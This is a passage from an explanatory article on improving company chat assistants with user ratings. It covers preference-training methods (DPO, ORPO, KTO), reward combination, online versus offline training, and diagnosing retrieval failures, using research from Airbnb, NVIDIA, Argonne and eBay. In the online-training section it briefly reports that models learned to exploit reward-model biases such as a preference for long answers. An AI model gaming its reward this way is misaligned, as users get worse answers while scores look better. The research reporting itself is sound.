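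At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 · ln 4, about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly affect training more than pairs it has already learned.

The loss would also fall to 0.63 if the preferred answer dropped to 80% of its original probability and the rejected one to 20%, because the ratio between them is again 4. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making a good answer less likely. Some researchers add an imitation term to prevent this. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that the term did not help in their experiments, where the preferred answers had not lost much probability. A company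 can detect the problem by tracking the two probabilities separately.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) has imitation built in. Hong and colleagues designed it to teach a model a new domain and its users' preferences in a single stage:

L_ORPO = −ln P(y₁ | x) − λ · ln σ( ln[odds(y₁ | x) / odds(y₂ | x)] )

P(y | x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word-pieces that a model generates one at a time. Using this mean keeps long answers from automatically looking improbable. The odds are P / (1 − P). The first term rewards imitation of the preferred answer, and the second, the comparison term, widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. λ sets the weight of the comparison term. If P is 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the imitation term is 0.51 and the comparison term, before weighting, is 0.37. With λ at 0.1,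 the value Hong and colleagues used for one 7-billion-parameter model, the total is 0.55, nearly all of it from imitation.

ORPO needs less memory and compute because it doesn't use a copy of the starting model. But without that copy, it has no term that keeps the policy near π₀. This matters little for the raw models on which Hong and colleagues mostly tested it, but more for an assistant whose starting model has already had months of careful training. ORPO also gives heavy weight to imitating preferred answers, so they have to be worth copying, which an expert's correction usually is and the better of two mediocre answers is not.

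### Training directly on thumbs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) accepts unpaired ratings as they are. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge gains and losses. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. KTO treats a rated answer in a similar way. The loss for one answer is:

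L_KTO = w₊ · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀))) for a liked answer

L_KTO = w₋ · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r))) for a disliked answer

Here r is ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the change in the answer's log-probability since training began. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and w₊ and w₋ are the weights for liked and disliked answers. Training lowers the loss by raising r relative to z₀ for liked answers and lowering it for disliked ones.

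Calculating z₀ exactly would require the model to write many new answers at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from a small batch of rated answers, by pairing each question with the answer to a different question and averaging the changes in log-probability. If the average is negative, they use zero. The estimate is rough, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the guide to a free implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time to keep it usable.

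Suppose one update, partway through training, uses two rated answers. An employee liked the answer "You can claim up to 60 euros". The starting model gave it a probability of 10% and the current policy gives it 30%, so r is ln 3, or 1.10. Another employee disliked an answer that stated the outdated limit of 80 euros. Its probability has risen from 10% to 20%, so r is ln 2, or 0.69. Let z₀ be 0.2 and β be 0.5. This β is within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for models that have already had preference training. Both weights are 1 for now.

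For the liked answer, β · (r − z₀) is 0.45 and σ(0.45) is 0.61, so the loss is 0.39. For the disliked answer, β · (z₀ − r) is −0.25 and σ(−0.25) is 0.44, so the loss is 0.56. The loss is higher for the disliked answer because the model has made that answer more likely.

The strength of the push on each answer's log-probability is w · β · σ · (1 − σ). This comes to 0.5 · 0.61 · 0.39 = 0.119 upwards for the liked answer and 0.5 · 0.44 · 0.56 = 0.123 downwards for the disliked one. If a training step could change the two log-probabilities directly by these amounts, the liked answer would rise from 30% to 34% and the disliked one would fall from 20% to 18%. (A real step adjusts millions or billions of shared parameters, moves them much less, and changes other answers too.)

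The push weakens as r moves far from z₀ in either direction. If β · (r − z₀) were 3, the push would be less than a fifth of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because if the model keeps making a liked answer less likely, the label may be wrong. The weaker push limits the harm from a careless click. The drawback is that a model trained with KTO may also fail to learn from a correct but difficult rating, such as the only thumbs-down on a rare kind of error.

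### Weighting 729 likes against 495 dislikes

With equal weights, the more common rating has more influence in total. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(w₊ · number of likes) / (w₋ · number of dislikes)

lies between 1 and 1.5. For NVIDIA's ratings, equal weights give 729 / 495, or 1.47, which is just inside the range. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, from 1 to 4/3. To meet it with w₊ at 1, w₋ must be between 1.10 and 1.47. At 1.47 the two kinds of rating have equal total influence, and in the worked update the disliked answer would fall to 17% instead of 18%.

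These ranges are rules of thumb from experiments with differing results. Ethayarajh and colleagues got their best results with a ratio of 4:3 on some datasets and 1:1 on another. They also suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, which seems to be the case for an assistant that tells staff what they may spend. Setting w₋ to 2 would make NVIDIA's ratio 0.74.

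Each assistant needs its own weights. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73% to 76% of the thumbs that users gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude in October and November 2024 were positive, so w₋ would need to be about 3 for thumbs-down to have as much influence as thumbs-up. At Adobe, thumbs-down outnumbered thumbs-up. However, no choice of weights removes the selection bias.

### How the methods compare

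In the original KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate liked and disliked answers. This lost the information about which answer beat the other, but KTO still matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, they kept a single answer per question, which cut the training data by 72%. A language model rated the resulting answers above reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs, a gap within the margin of error. When people judged the versions trained on all the data, KTO won 73% of comparisons with the reference answers and DPO won 62%. In another test, KTO beat DPO after the researchers had discarded 90% of the liked answers and raised w₊ to compensate.

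Ethayarajh and colleagues used public preference datasets, not thumbs ratings of a workplace assistant's answers. They call their rule for splitting the pairs into single labels naive. A rejected answer may be perfectly good, and a thumbs-down from someone who wanted more money back is a different kind of error from any in those datasets. The results are good evidence that KTO can learn from single labels, but little evidence about whether workplace thumbs are good labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in real deployments.

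"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when each rating is a thumbs up or down on a single answer, especially if one kind is much rarer. For pairs of answers, it predicts that DPO will do better if the labels are consistent and KTO will do better if they are noisy or contradictory. It supports this partly with a proof about users who disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The best DPO policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β). With β at 1, that factor is only 1.5, so if the starting model favoured B by two to one, DPO would still produce B more often. KTO with equal weights on good and bad ratings would keep pushing the model towards A. At the more usual β of 0.1, the factor is 58, so DPO would still favour B only if the starting model favoured it by more than 58 to one, although the probabilities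 of two long answers can easily differ that much.

DPO has since become the most widely adopted method for training on preferences, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). Lanchantin and colleagues describe it and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the gold standard. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. KTO and ORPO remain standard alternatives. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) and *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) both test them alongside DPO, and the second warns that such methods can be highly sensitive to the balance between classes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that the direct methods have added options without making RLHF obsolete.

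DPO's popularity is a weak reason to choose it if a company has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because DPO trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other, and the company would first have to construct those pairs. KTO and a classifier can both be trained on individual ratings. A classifier can also score new answers, which becomes important once the model has learned what it can from the old ones.

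### Combining several scores

Since the employer cares about more than approval, a company may want to score each answer in several ways. Suppose that it uses three scores from 0 to 1: quality, which is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up; sources, which measures how well current documents support the answer; and safety, which measures compliance with the company's rules. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

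r = a · quality + b · sources + c · safety

where a, b and c are weights that the company chooses. The alternative is a threshold: an answer must reach a minimum on some scores, and gets no reward if it fails. In this invented example, the first answer relies on last year's travel policy:

| Answer | Quality | Sources | Safety | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Quality, if sources reach 0.5 |
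|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, up to 80 euros" | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "60 euros; you pay the rest" | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

A pleasing answer can make up for bad sources under the first set of weights but not under the second. The data don't show which set is right, so the choice has to depend on what the employer wants. The scores must also be on the same scale. A Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero or natural range, so if a raw one is added to a probability, either could dominate the total.

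A threshold rules out the trade-off, so it suits rules that the assistant must never break. However, it ignores differences between scores on the same side of it. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer with a source score of 0.49 gets the same reward as one with 0, and raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9 adds nothing. If every answer the model writes to a question falls below the threshold, they all get zero, and training has no way to favour the better ones. A sensible compromise is to use thresholds for firm rules and weights for everything else.

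Reinforcement learning can use the combined number directly. For DPO, the company can rank several answers to one question and pair the best with the worst, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with a single reward model's scores. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling answers above a cut-off as liked and those below as disliked, and giving extreme scores more weight, so a five-star answer would count for more than a four-star one. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes ORPO as potentially less flexible for combining rewards.

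Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, tested the effect of training on one kind of reward alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat requests, with a reward model scoring its answers, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 47% to 35%. Training instead on maths problems with an automatic checker raised accuracy to 59% but barely improved the model's chat answers. Training on both raised maths accuracy to 57% and produced slightly better chat answers than chat training alone. Each question had only one kind of reward, so the experiment does not compare weights with thresholds. It suggests that a company training on likes should mix in questions with checkable answers, such as reimbursement limits and leave entitlements, so that the model doesn't lose accuracy.

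### Old logs and fresh answers

Training on answers that users have already rated is *offline* training. In *online* training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and these are scored immediately. Users cannot do this scoring because a training run needs thousands of judgements within hours, so online training on user ratings requires a classifier or reward model to score the answers in their place.

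How often the policy supplies new answers can make a large difference. Lanchantin and colleagues varied only this, starting from the same Llama model and the same reward model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with a reference model's, the starting model won 27% of comparisons. DPO raised this to 53% with answers written before training began and to 83% with fresh answers at every step. GRPO, which is always online, reached 75%. DPO with answers refreshed every ten steps reached 82%, so refreshing them at every step seems unnecessary. The researchers note that the model may have exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, although they corrected for length when choosing among saved versions and chose a test that does the same.

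Old answers leave gaps because they show only how an earlier version of the model behaved. If the old assistant put the taxi limit after three paragraphs of disclaimers and users disliked it, a new model that never writes such disclaimers learns little from their thumbs-down. The new model may also have faults that don't appear in the log. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds that offline data can reinforce bad behaviour already present in the model that produced it. Lambert advises collecting preferences on answers from the same family of models as the one in training, so a company's log becomes less useful if the company switches to another supplier's model.

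Fresh answers are not always better, however. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for one round of DPO, either on stored answers from UltraFeedback or on the model's own new answers. The same preference model labelled both sets. The win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, were:

| Model | Before | After stored answers | After fresh answers |
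|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (before preference training) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Their explanation is that a weak model first needs varied examples that it could not write itself, and benefits from its own answers only once those are good enough. Zephyr's results fit this explanation. After a first round of training on stored answers, a second round on fresh answers raised its score by 12.5 points, while a second round on stored answers raised it by 3. A workplace assistant today would start from a model much more like Llama-3 than Phi-2, which is a reason to use fresh answers. Its logs are also narrower than UltraFeedback, whose answers came from many different models, so they may lack the variety that helped Zephyr.

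Online training is risky because it gives the policy many chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, offline DPO improved on the starting model and kept its gain, while online DPO with the same external reward model hardly improved. The researchers blame a feedback loop in which the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also warns that online training may disappoint unless the reward model is updated as the policy changes. For a company, that means releasing the new version to some users, collecting ratings on its answers and retraining the classifier before going further.

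Part of the benefit may come from the reward model rather than from freshness. In controlled experiments, Zhang (2026), *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that the separate preference model was a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. Zhang then trained such a model first and used its predicted probabilities in offline training, which gave results comparable to repeated DPO with about 42% less training time. This would suit a company with a small log of ratings, since a classifier trained on them can score answers that no user rated.

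Workplace logs also go out of date in a way that most public datasets do not. The answer "You can claim up to 80 euros" deserved its thumbs-up under last year's policy, but a training example containing only the question and that answer now teaches the model the wrong limit. If the example also includes the passages the assistant retrieved at the time, the same rating can teach the model to report whatever limit the documents give.

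## How can source ratings show which part of the assistant to change?

Training the answering model helps only if that model caused the bad answer, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which part did. Suppose the assistant tells the employee that she can claim 80 euros for her taxi when the limit is 60, and she gives the answer a thumbs-down. The router may have chosen the wrong branch, the rephrasing model may have garbled her question, or the retriever may have missed the current travel policy. The re-ranking step may have put last year's policy first, or the answering model may have misread the right one.

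### Where wrong answers start

In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) put questions from three public datasets through five open-source RAG systems and recorded which stages failed in 1,500 runs. The final answer was wrong in 357 runs, and in 71% of those at least one stage before the answering model had failed. A company that trained its answering model on complaints about such answers would often be training it to compensate for a bad search.

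They illustrate the problem with an imaginary company chatbot. An employee asks how many days of parental leave new staff get, and the chatbot replies that the documents do not contain this information. The retriever had found the right passage but the answering model did not use it, though the reply makes it look as if the search failed. Another employee asks what GDPR stands for and gets the right answer. The retriever had missed the definition, and the model answered from general knowledge. The employee would probably give a thumbs-up, although the same retriever might fail on a question about the company's taxi limit, which the model could not answer from general knowledge.

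Lucky answers of this kind were common in the real runs. At least one stage failed in 37% of the 1,500 runs, and over a third of the runs with a failed stage still ended in a correct answer. A thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence that every stage worked.

### What a source rating adds

A source rating judges a cited document, so it is relevant to whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer the user's question and, if not, whether the document collection contains the answer anywhere. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) ask these two questions about every failure of an assistant that helps scientists use Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers.

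If the passages were enough, the fault lies with the answering model or its instructions. If they were not enough but the collection contains the answer, the search failed. If the collection doesn't contain it, somebody has to write the missing document. At Argonne, language models answer both questions from the logs, but a user who opens the citation can sometimes answer them too:

| Answer she disliked | Her source rating | Likely fault |
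|---|---|---|
| "80 euros" | Relevant: the current policy, which gives 60 | The answering model misread it |
| "80 euros" | Irrelevant: last year's policy. She names the current one as missing, and it is in the collection | The search |
| "80 euros" | Irrelevant: last year's policy. Nobody has uploaded the current one | The document collection |
| "60 euros; you pay the rest" | Relevant: the current policy | Perhaps none: she dislikes the rule |

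Jiang and colleagues ask about the sources before they score the answer, because a bad search usually makes the answer inaccurate and incomplete. If they scored the answer first, they would attribute the retriever's mistakes to the answering model.

Source ratings give only limited evidence of which part of the assistant to change. A relevant passage may still leave out the fact the user needs. She sees only the documents the assistant cited, while the model may have read others, and she can name a missing document only if she knows it exists. Her rating also doesn't show which stage of the search went wrong.

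Developers need logs to trace a poor source rating to the part of the assistant that caused it. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes three earlier chatbots at NVIDIA and lists what developers need to record: how the system rephrased the question, which passages it stored and retrieved, how it ranked them, and the final prompt. If the rephrased question is about train fares and the user's question was not, the rephrasing model is at fault. If the current policy ranked fortieth in the results and the answering model receives only eight passages, the ranker is at fault.

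### Turning source labels into training examples

Labels of "relevant", "irrelevant" and "missing" can train the search stages directly. A retriever turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. One common training penalty is:

L = −ln( e^(20 · s(q, d₊)) / Σ e^(20 · s(q, d)) )

Here s measures the similarity between the question q and a passage and is at most 1, and d₊ is a passage that somebody labelled relevant. The sum runs over d₊ and the irrelevant passages. The factor of 20, a common setting, magnifies small differences in similarity.

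Suppose the taxi question has a similarity of 0.6 to the travel policy and 0.7 to a passage about taxis home after late shifts, which the employee labelled irrelevant. The fraction is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13. If training reverses the two similarities, the penalty falls to 0.13. If the only irrelevant passage is instead the cafeteria menu, with a similarity of 0.2, the penalty is almost zero from the start and the retriever learns almost nothing. An "irrelevant" label is therefore most useful on a passage that looks relevant, which engineers call a hard negative.

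A ranker takes the question and one passage together as input and predicts the probability that the passage is relevant. It can learn with the same penalty as the classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but with the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant".

The "missing" label may be the most useful one for improving the retriever. Users can label a passage relevant only if the retriever found it, so these labels mostly confirm what the retriever does well. When a user labels a document missing and it is in the collection, the label provides an example of a passage the retriever should have found.

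Training a retriever on a company's own material can help a lot. In *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024) built a human-resources chatbot with the software company SAP, using about 50,000 articles. A retriever trained on SAP's questions and matching articles put the right article first 22% of the time, compared with 11% for a general-purpose retriever from OpenAI. Both figures are low partly because many articles differed only in the region or employee role they covered, so an article counted as wrong might still contain the answer.

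Near-duplicates like these make "irrelevant" labels risky. If an employee in Canada rejects the German vacation policy, her label is correct for her but would be wrong for a colleague in Berlin, so the training example should include her country as well as her question. SAP's chatbot also used each employee's country, region and employment status to filter out articles that did not apply. This kind of filtering requires no ratings.

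Treating unrated passages as irrelevant is also a mistake. *Knowledge-Aware Diverse Reranking for Cross-Source Question Answering* (2025) reports no significant improvement from training a ranker with 16 kinds of hard negative, possibly because some of the supposed negatives were relevant. Akkiraju and colleagues also had no significant success training an embedding model for NVIDIA's financial chatbot, and started collecting better human labels to try again.

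### Airbnb's support agents

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, collected both answer ratings and source labels during live work at Airbnb, where an assistant drafts replies for customer support agents. (These agents are people.) Forty of them, serving customers in the United States, annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each. They worked in a messaging channel where customers could wait hours for a reply. The assistant offered two drafts, and the agent recorded:

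- which draft was better, and by how much
- whether they adopted a draft, and why
- whether each document behind the drafts was relevant
- which information was missing

Airbnb used the document labels to train its retriever and ranker. It trained the answering model on the preferences with ORPO, which teaches a model to imitate the preferred answer and to favour it over the rejected one. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained another version on labels that Airbnb had collected offline, from logged and simulated conversations.

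| Measure | Before | After offline labels | After live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The retriever searches about ten thousand documents, and Recall@75 is the share of the relevant ones that it places in its top 75. Precision@8 is the share of the top eight documents after ranking that are relevant. Helpfulness is an automatic score that combines the outputs of GPT-4 and a model trained on human preferences, each of which agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time.

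Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites documents A and B and the person cites A, C and D, the score is 0.25, because they share one document out of four. The score rose by 38% after training, but to only 0.134, so the model and the people still mostly cited different documents.

People also preferred the retrained system's replies, choosing them in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%. Agents' adoption of drafts rose by 4.5%, and updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

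These results are good evidence that the combined changes worked, but they don't show how much each one contributed. The search models and the answering model both changed in the final comparison, so some of the gain in helpfulness may come from finding better documents. The test cases were the most recent tenth of the live annotations, which probably favoured the models trained on the other nine tenths over those trained on offline labels.

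Filtering may explain much of the advantage of live labels. A language model removed 14% of the examples for the search models and 35% of those for the answering model, mainly because they were inconsistent or did not follow the instructions. When Zhao and colleagues turned this filter off, recall was 0.670, precision was 0.394 and citation correctness was 0.112, the same as with the offline labels. A company that collects source ratings should probably budget for cleaning them.

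### When preference alone makes citations worse

A separate experiment at Airbnb is a warning to any company that plans to train on approval. Zhao and colleagues trained the answering model on pairs in which the agent had found one draft clearly better, and then on only those pairs whose preferred draft the agent had also adopted. (The starting scores differ from those in the main results.)

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
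|---|---|---|
| None | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted drafts only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made the replies more helpful by Airbnb's measure but the citations worse. Keeping only adopted drafts reversed the decline in citation quality but lost two thirds of the gain in helpfulness. This is probably because agents take more care over a reply that a customer will receive than over a choice between two drafts. However, the experiment did not include a comparison with an equally small random sample of pairs, so the smaller amount of data may explain some of the difference.

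The raters matter as much as the method. Airbnb's agents answer customers' questions for a living and had a special tool for finding missing documents. Reviewers found that the relevance labels were consistent with what the agents had told the customer 92% of the time, compared with 44% for the offline labels. Few employees asking about a taxi claim would complete all four steps. Each step took the agents a median of one to two minutes, which adds up to about an hour a day for 11 cases.

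In a test on about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues found that agents could leave the first three annotation steps until after they had replied, with no meaningful loss of quality. But agreement on missing information was 76% when agents recorded it at once and 64% when they recorded it later. This suggests that a workplace assistant's chat window should ask "What were you looking for?" straight away and leave longer questions for later.

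The retriever learned best when its training data included labels on which agents and reviewers disagreed, while the ranker did best with agreed labels only. Source ratings from ordinary users are noisy, so it may be sensible to try them on the retriever first. Helpfulness also improved much less in stronger models. With the same training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.379 to 0.606, but a 70-billion-parameter one rose only from 0.632 to 0.644. A company that starts with a strong model may therefore gain more from improving search than from training the answering model.

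### NVIDIA's unexplained complaints

NVInfo's raters were ordinary employees, so its results are closer to what most companies can expect. Its 1,224 ratings took three months to collect. The feedback form let users comment on whether the cited sources were useful, but Shukla and colleagues found that most users gave only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

NVIDIA traced 26 of the 495 thumbs-down to the router and estimated that about 16 came from the rephrasing model. It labelled the remaining 453, or 91.5%, "other". These may include failures of retrieval, ranking, writing and citation, as well as correct answers that users disliked. NVIDIA repaired the router and the rephrasing model, the two stages whose failures it could identify.

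Even routing and rephrasing errors were hard to count. A language model flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, but only 32 were. Shukla and colleagues describe the model as 77% accurate at finding routing errors, but on these figures 77% of its flags were false alarms. They also count 26 routing errors elsewhere and do not explain the difference. People read 250 of the complaints and found ten clear rephrasing errors. In one, an employee in the Netherlands had asked when pay day was, and the system searched for pay dates in the United States.

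NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning for the repair, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For the router, it combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples, removed duplicates and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 60% of the rest. On the other 40%, the new router was right 96% of the time, as was the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced. The new router cost less to run and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

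To improve rephrasing, NVIDIA chose four of the ten errors, wrote better versions and had a large model generate 5,000 similar examples. On held-out examples from this set, the fine-tuned model scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the old one, and took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9. These test questions were also synthetic, so the gain on employees' real questions may be larger or smaller. Shukla and colleagues show that the new system correctly answers the questions about Canadian vacation days and the RESS team, but they report no approval rate after the repair.

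Akkiraju and colleagues wrote in 2024 that NVIDIA had begun to gather user feedback but had not yet built a continuous learning pipeline with RLHF. They added that feedback is hard to use this way if the supplier of the underlying model does not let customers train it. The 2025 work still did not include RLHF. With 453 of 495 complaints unexplained, a reward model could probably have learned little from them about the answering model.

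### Tracing complaints automatically

Newer tools could reduce the number of unexplained complaints. Naveed and colleagues built one that uses the logs to check every stage and doesn't need a correct answer for comparison. It found 78% of the faulty stages, and 68% of the stages it flagged were faulty. It takes about five seconds and half a cent per question, so checking NVIDIA's 453 unexplained complaints would cost less than three dollars. Because about a third of its flags are wrong, it is better suited to choosing which cases people should read than to triggering repairs by itself.

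Jiang and colleagues reviewed 2,174 of the Argonne assistant's answers. At first, they could not determine the cause of a failure, or whether there was one, in 41% of cases. After they improved the diagnosis, this fell to 14%, mainly because the check on the retrieved passages now gave a result in cases where it had given none before. In a sample of 150 cases labelled by experts, the improved diagnosis matched the experts' view in 123, compared with 108 for the earlier version. About two thirds of these cases were labelled by only one expert, so the labels are uncertain.

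In a set of questions based on real traffic, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the document collection. Argonne therefore has more to gain from improving its search than from writing new pages or retraining the answering model, though an analyst who looked only at the answers could easily have concluded the opposite.

Argonne did this without user ratings, but source ratings can still draw attention to the answers that mattered to users, and they provide an independent check on the automatic diagnosis. A user may also know of a document that is missing from the collection, which a search could not reveal.

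### A reward model for answers based on documents

When the passages were good but the answer was bad, training the answering model is a reasonable option. This training needs a reward that measures how well an answer uses its documents. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for this purpose in *RAG-Reward*. They gave 12 language models three kinds of task: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news articles. For each task, they took two models' answers and had OpenAI's o3-mini choose the better one.

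The judge, o3-mini, compared the answers on four criteria: whether they invented anything, whether they covered all the relevant information, whether they were concise and, for the web questions, whether they referred to their sources. The first two counted for more. The comparisons produced 35,000 preference pairs. People who judged a sample by the same criteria agreed with o3-mini 81% of the time.

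The reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, predicted o3-mini's choice in 84.3% of new pairs. The best of ten existing reward models was right in 75.9%, and several that scored very well on general tests of chat and reasoning did worse. The comparison is a little unfair because only the new model was trained on o3-mini's labels. Still, it suggests that a general reward model is a poor substitute for one trained to reflect what a company wants from a cited answer.

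To test the reward model in training, Zhang and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. After one round, people preferred the new answers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in 66% of 150 comparisons. This method is simpler than full reinforcement learning, which they did not try at scale.

None of the labels came from users, and the documents were public. A company could use the same design with its own policies and check o3-mini's role against a few hundred expert judgements. It should first remove the cases in which the search failed, because the criteria require an answer to follow the retrieved text even where that text contradicts what the model learned in training. If the retriever supplies last year's policy, the reward model can be expected to prefer the outdated "80 euros" to the current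 "60 euros".

### Retrain the model, or change something else

Tracing a complaint to a stage narrows the possible repairs but doesn't show which one to make. *RECTIFY* (2026) describes a tool that sorts failed answers into refusals, retrieval failures, unsupported claims and poor writing. It suggests repairs such as re-ranking the passages, dividing documents differently or tightening the prompt. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a customer support study, scores answers and evidence separately and uses the gap between the two scores to decide whether to work on the assistant or its documents.

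The remedy for a wrong, outdated or missing document is a new document. Retraining would be slower and would have to be repeated whenever the policy changed. If last year's travel policy is still in the collection, deleting it stops the assistant from using it to answer any later question about taxis. *Iterate Until Retrieved* reports that feedback contained enough detail for such a correction 42% of the time for a chat assistant and 22% of the time for an assistant that drafts replies to support tickets.

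Adding a document helps only if the retriever then finds it. Jiang and colleagues found that Argonne's collection had nothing on five AI coding assistants that users asked about, so they drafted a page. When they gave the page directly to the answering model, it used 20% of the necessary facts, up from 7% without the page. With an unrelated page of the same length, it used 6%. The test skipped the search, so 20% is the most the page could achieve. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues for judging systems by whether their behaviour changes after a correction, which a company can check by asking the question again in several ways.

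The prompt is the first thing to change if the passages were sufficient but the assistant keeps behaving in the same unwanted way. Argonne's assistant often asked for more details when it already had enough information. Jiang and colleagues changed its instructions and tested the new ones on 288 questions. The number of answers that asked for details fell from 128 to 101 with one language model and from 68 to 37 with another. But the number of cases where the assistant should have asked and didn't rose from four to nine with the first model and from 17 to 24 with the second.

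Chance can easily look like a small improvement of this kind. In Argonne's tests, about a quarter of individual answers changed when the researchers reran the same system. They therefore compared each repair with a repeat run of the unchanged system, not with the original complaints. A company that regenerated 100 disliked answers with a new prompt would see some improve by chance, and without that comparison it might credit the prompt.

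The interface needs to change if the assistant lacks something that only the user can supply, or if users misunderstand what they see. An employee in Canada who gets the German vacation policy may need a country selector. If people often give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because they think an old policy still applies, showing the current policy's date beside the citation may help. Adobe made this kind of change when it gave users an option to override a mistaken refusal.

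Retraining makes sense when the same stage fails on many different questions, the necessary documents are in the collection, and a new prompt has not solved the problem. One thumbs-down on an 80-euro answer is therefore not enough to justify it. "Irrelevant" and "missing" labels point to a problem in the retriever or ranker, while corrected routes point to one in the router. Retraining the answering model makes sense when users rate the sources as relevant but the answer as bad, and an expert confirms that the model misused the sources.

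## Can users' behaviour and follow-up messages replace missing ratings?

Most employees never rate an answer, but nearly all of them react to it. They rephrase their question, copy a sentence into an email, open the cited policy, correct the assistant, thank it or close the window. A company can use these reactions, known as implicit feedback, as evidence of how satisfied users are. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than interface ratings and takes no extra effort from the user.

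### Stars and clicks at eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, compared the two kinds of feedback on eBay, where a model translated English product titles into Spanish. The study predates today's chat assistants, but both kinds of feedback came from the same live site.

eBay let shoppers rate translated product titles from one to five stars. It had ratings for 69,412 titles, half of which had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, their scores had no correlation with the shoppers', and the experts hardly agreed with one another. Some shoppers may have been rating the product or its picture rather than the translation. The translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 28.4 before training with the stars as rewards and 28.2 after. Training with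 randomly shuffled stars also gave 28.2.

The implicit feedback came from 164,065 usable records in which eBay had stored a shopper's Spanish search query with the translated title the shopper clicked. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for each word of a title that matched the query. If a shopper had searched for "candado" (lock) and the title said "cerradura", another word for a lock, they rewarded the model for using "candado" instead. BLEU rose to 34.5, and the titles' match with shoppers' queries rose from 46% to 68%.

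Most of that gain came from imitating the logged translations, not from the feedback. The original model had never seen a product title, and training it only to imitate those translations gave a BLEU score of 34.4 and a match of 63%. The queries added the small remainder because they recorded what the shopper was looking for in her own words, which star ratings and clicks do not. Comparison with plain imitation is also a useful test for later methods, because any training on a company's logs can teach a model the company's vocabulary.

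### What the log shows

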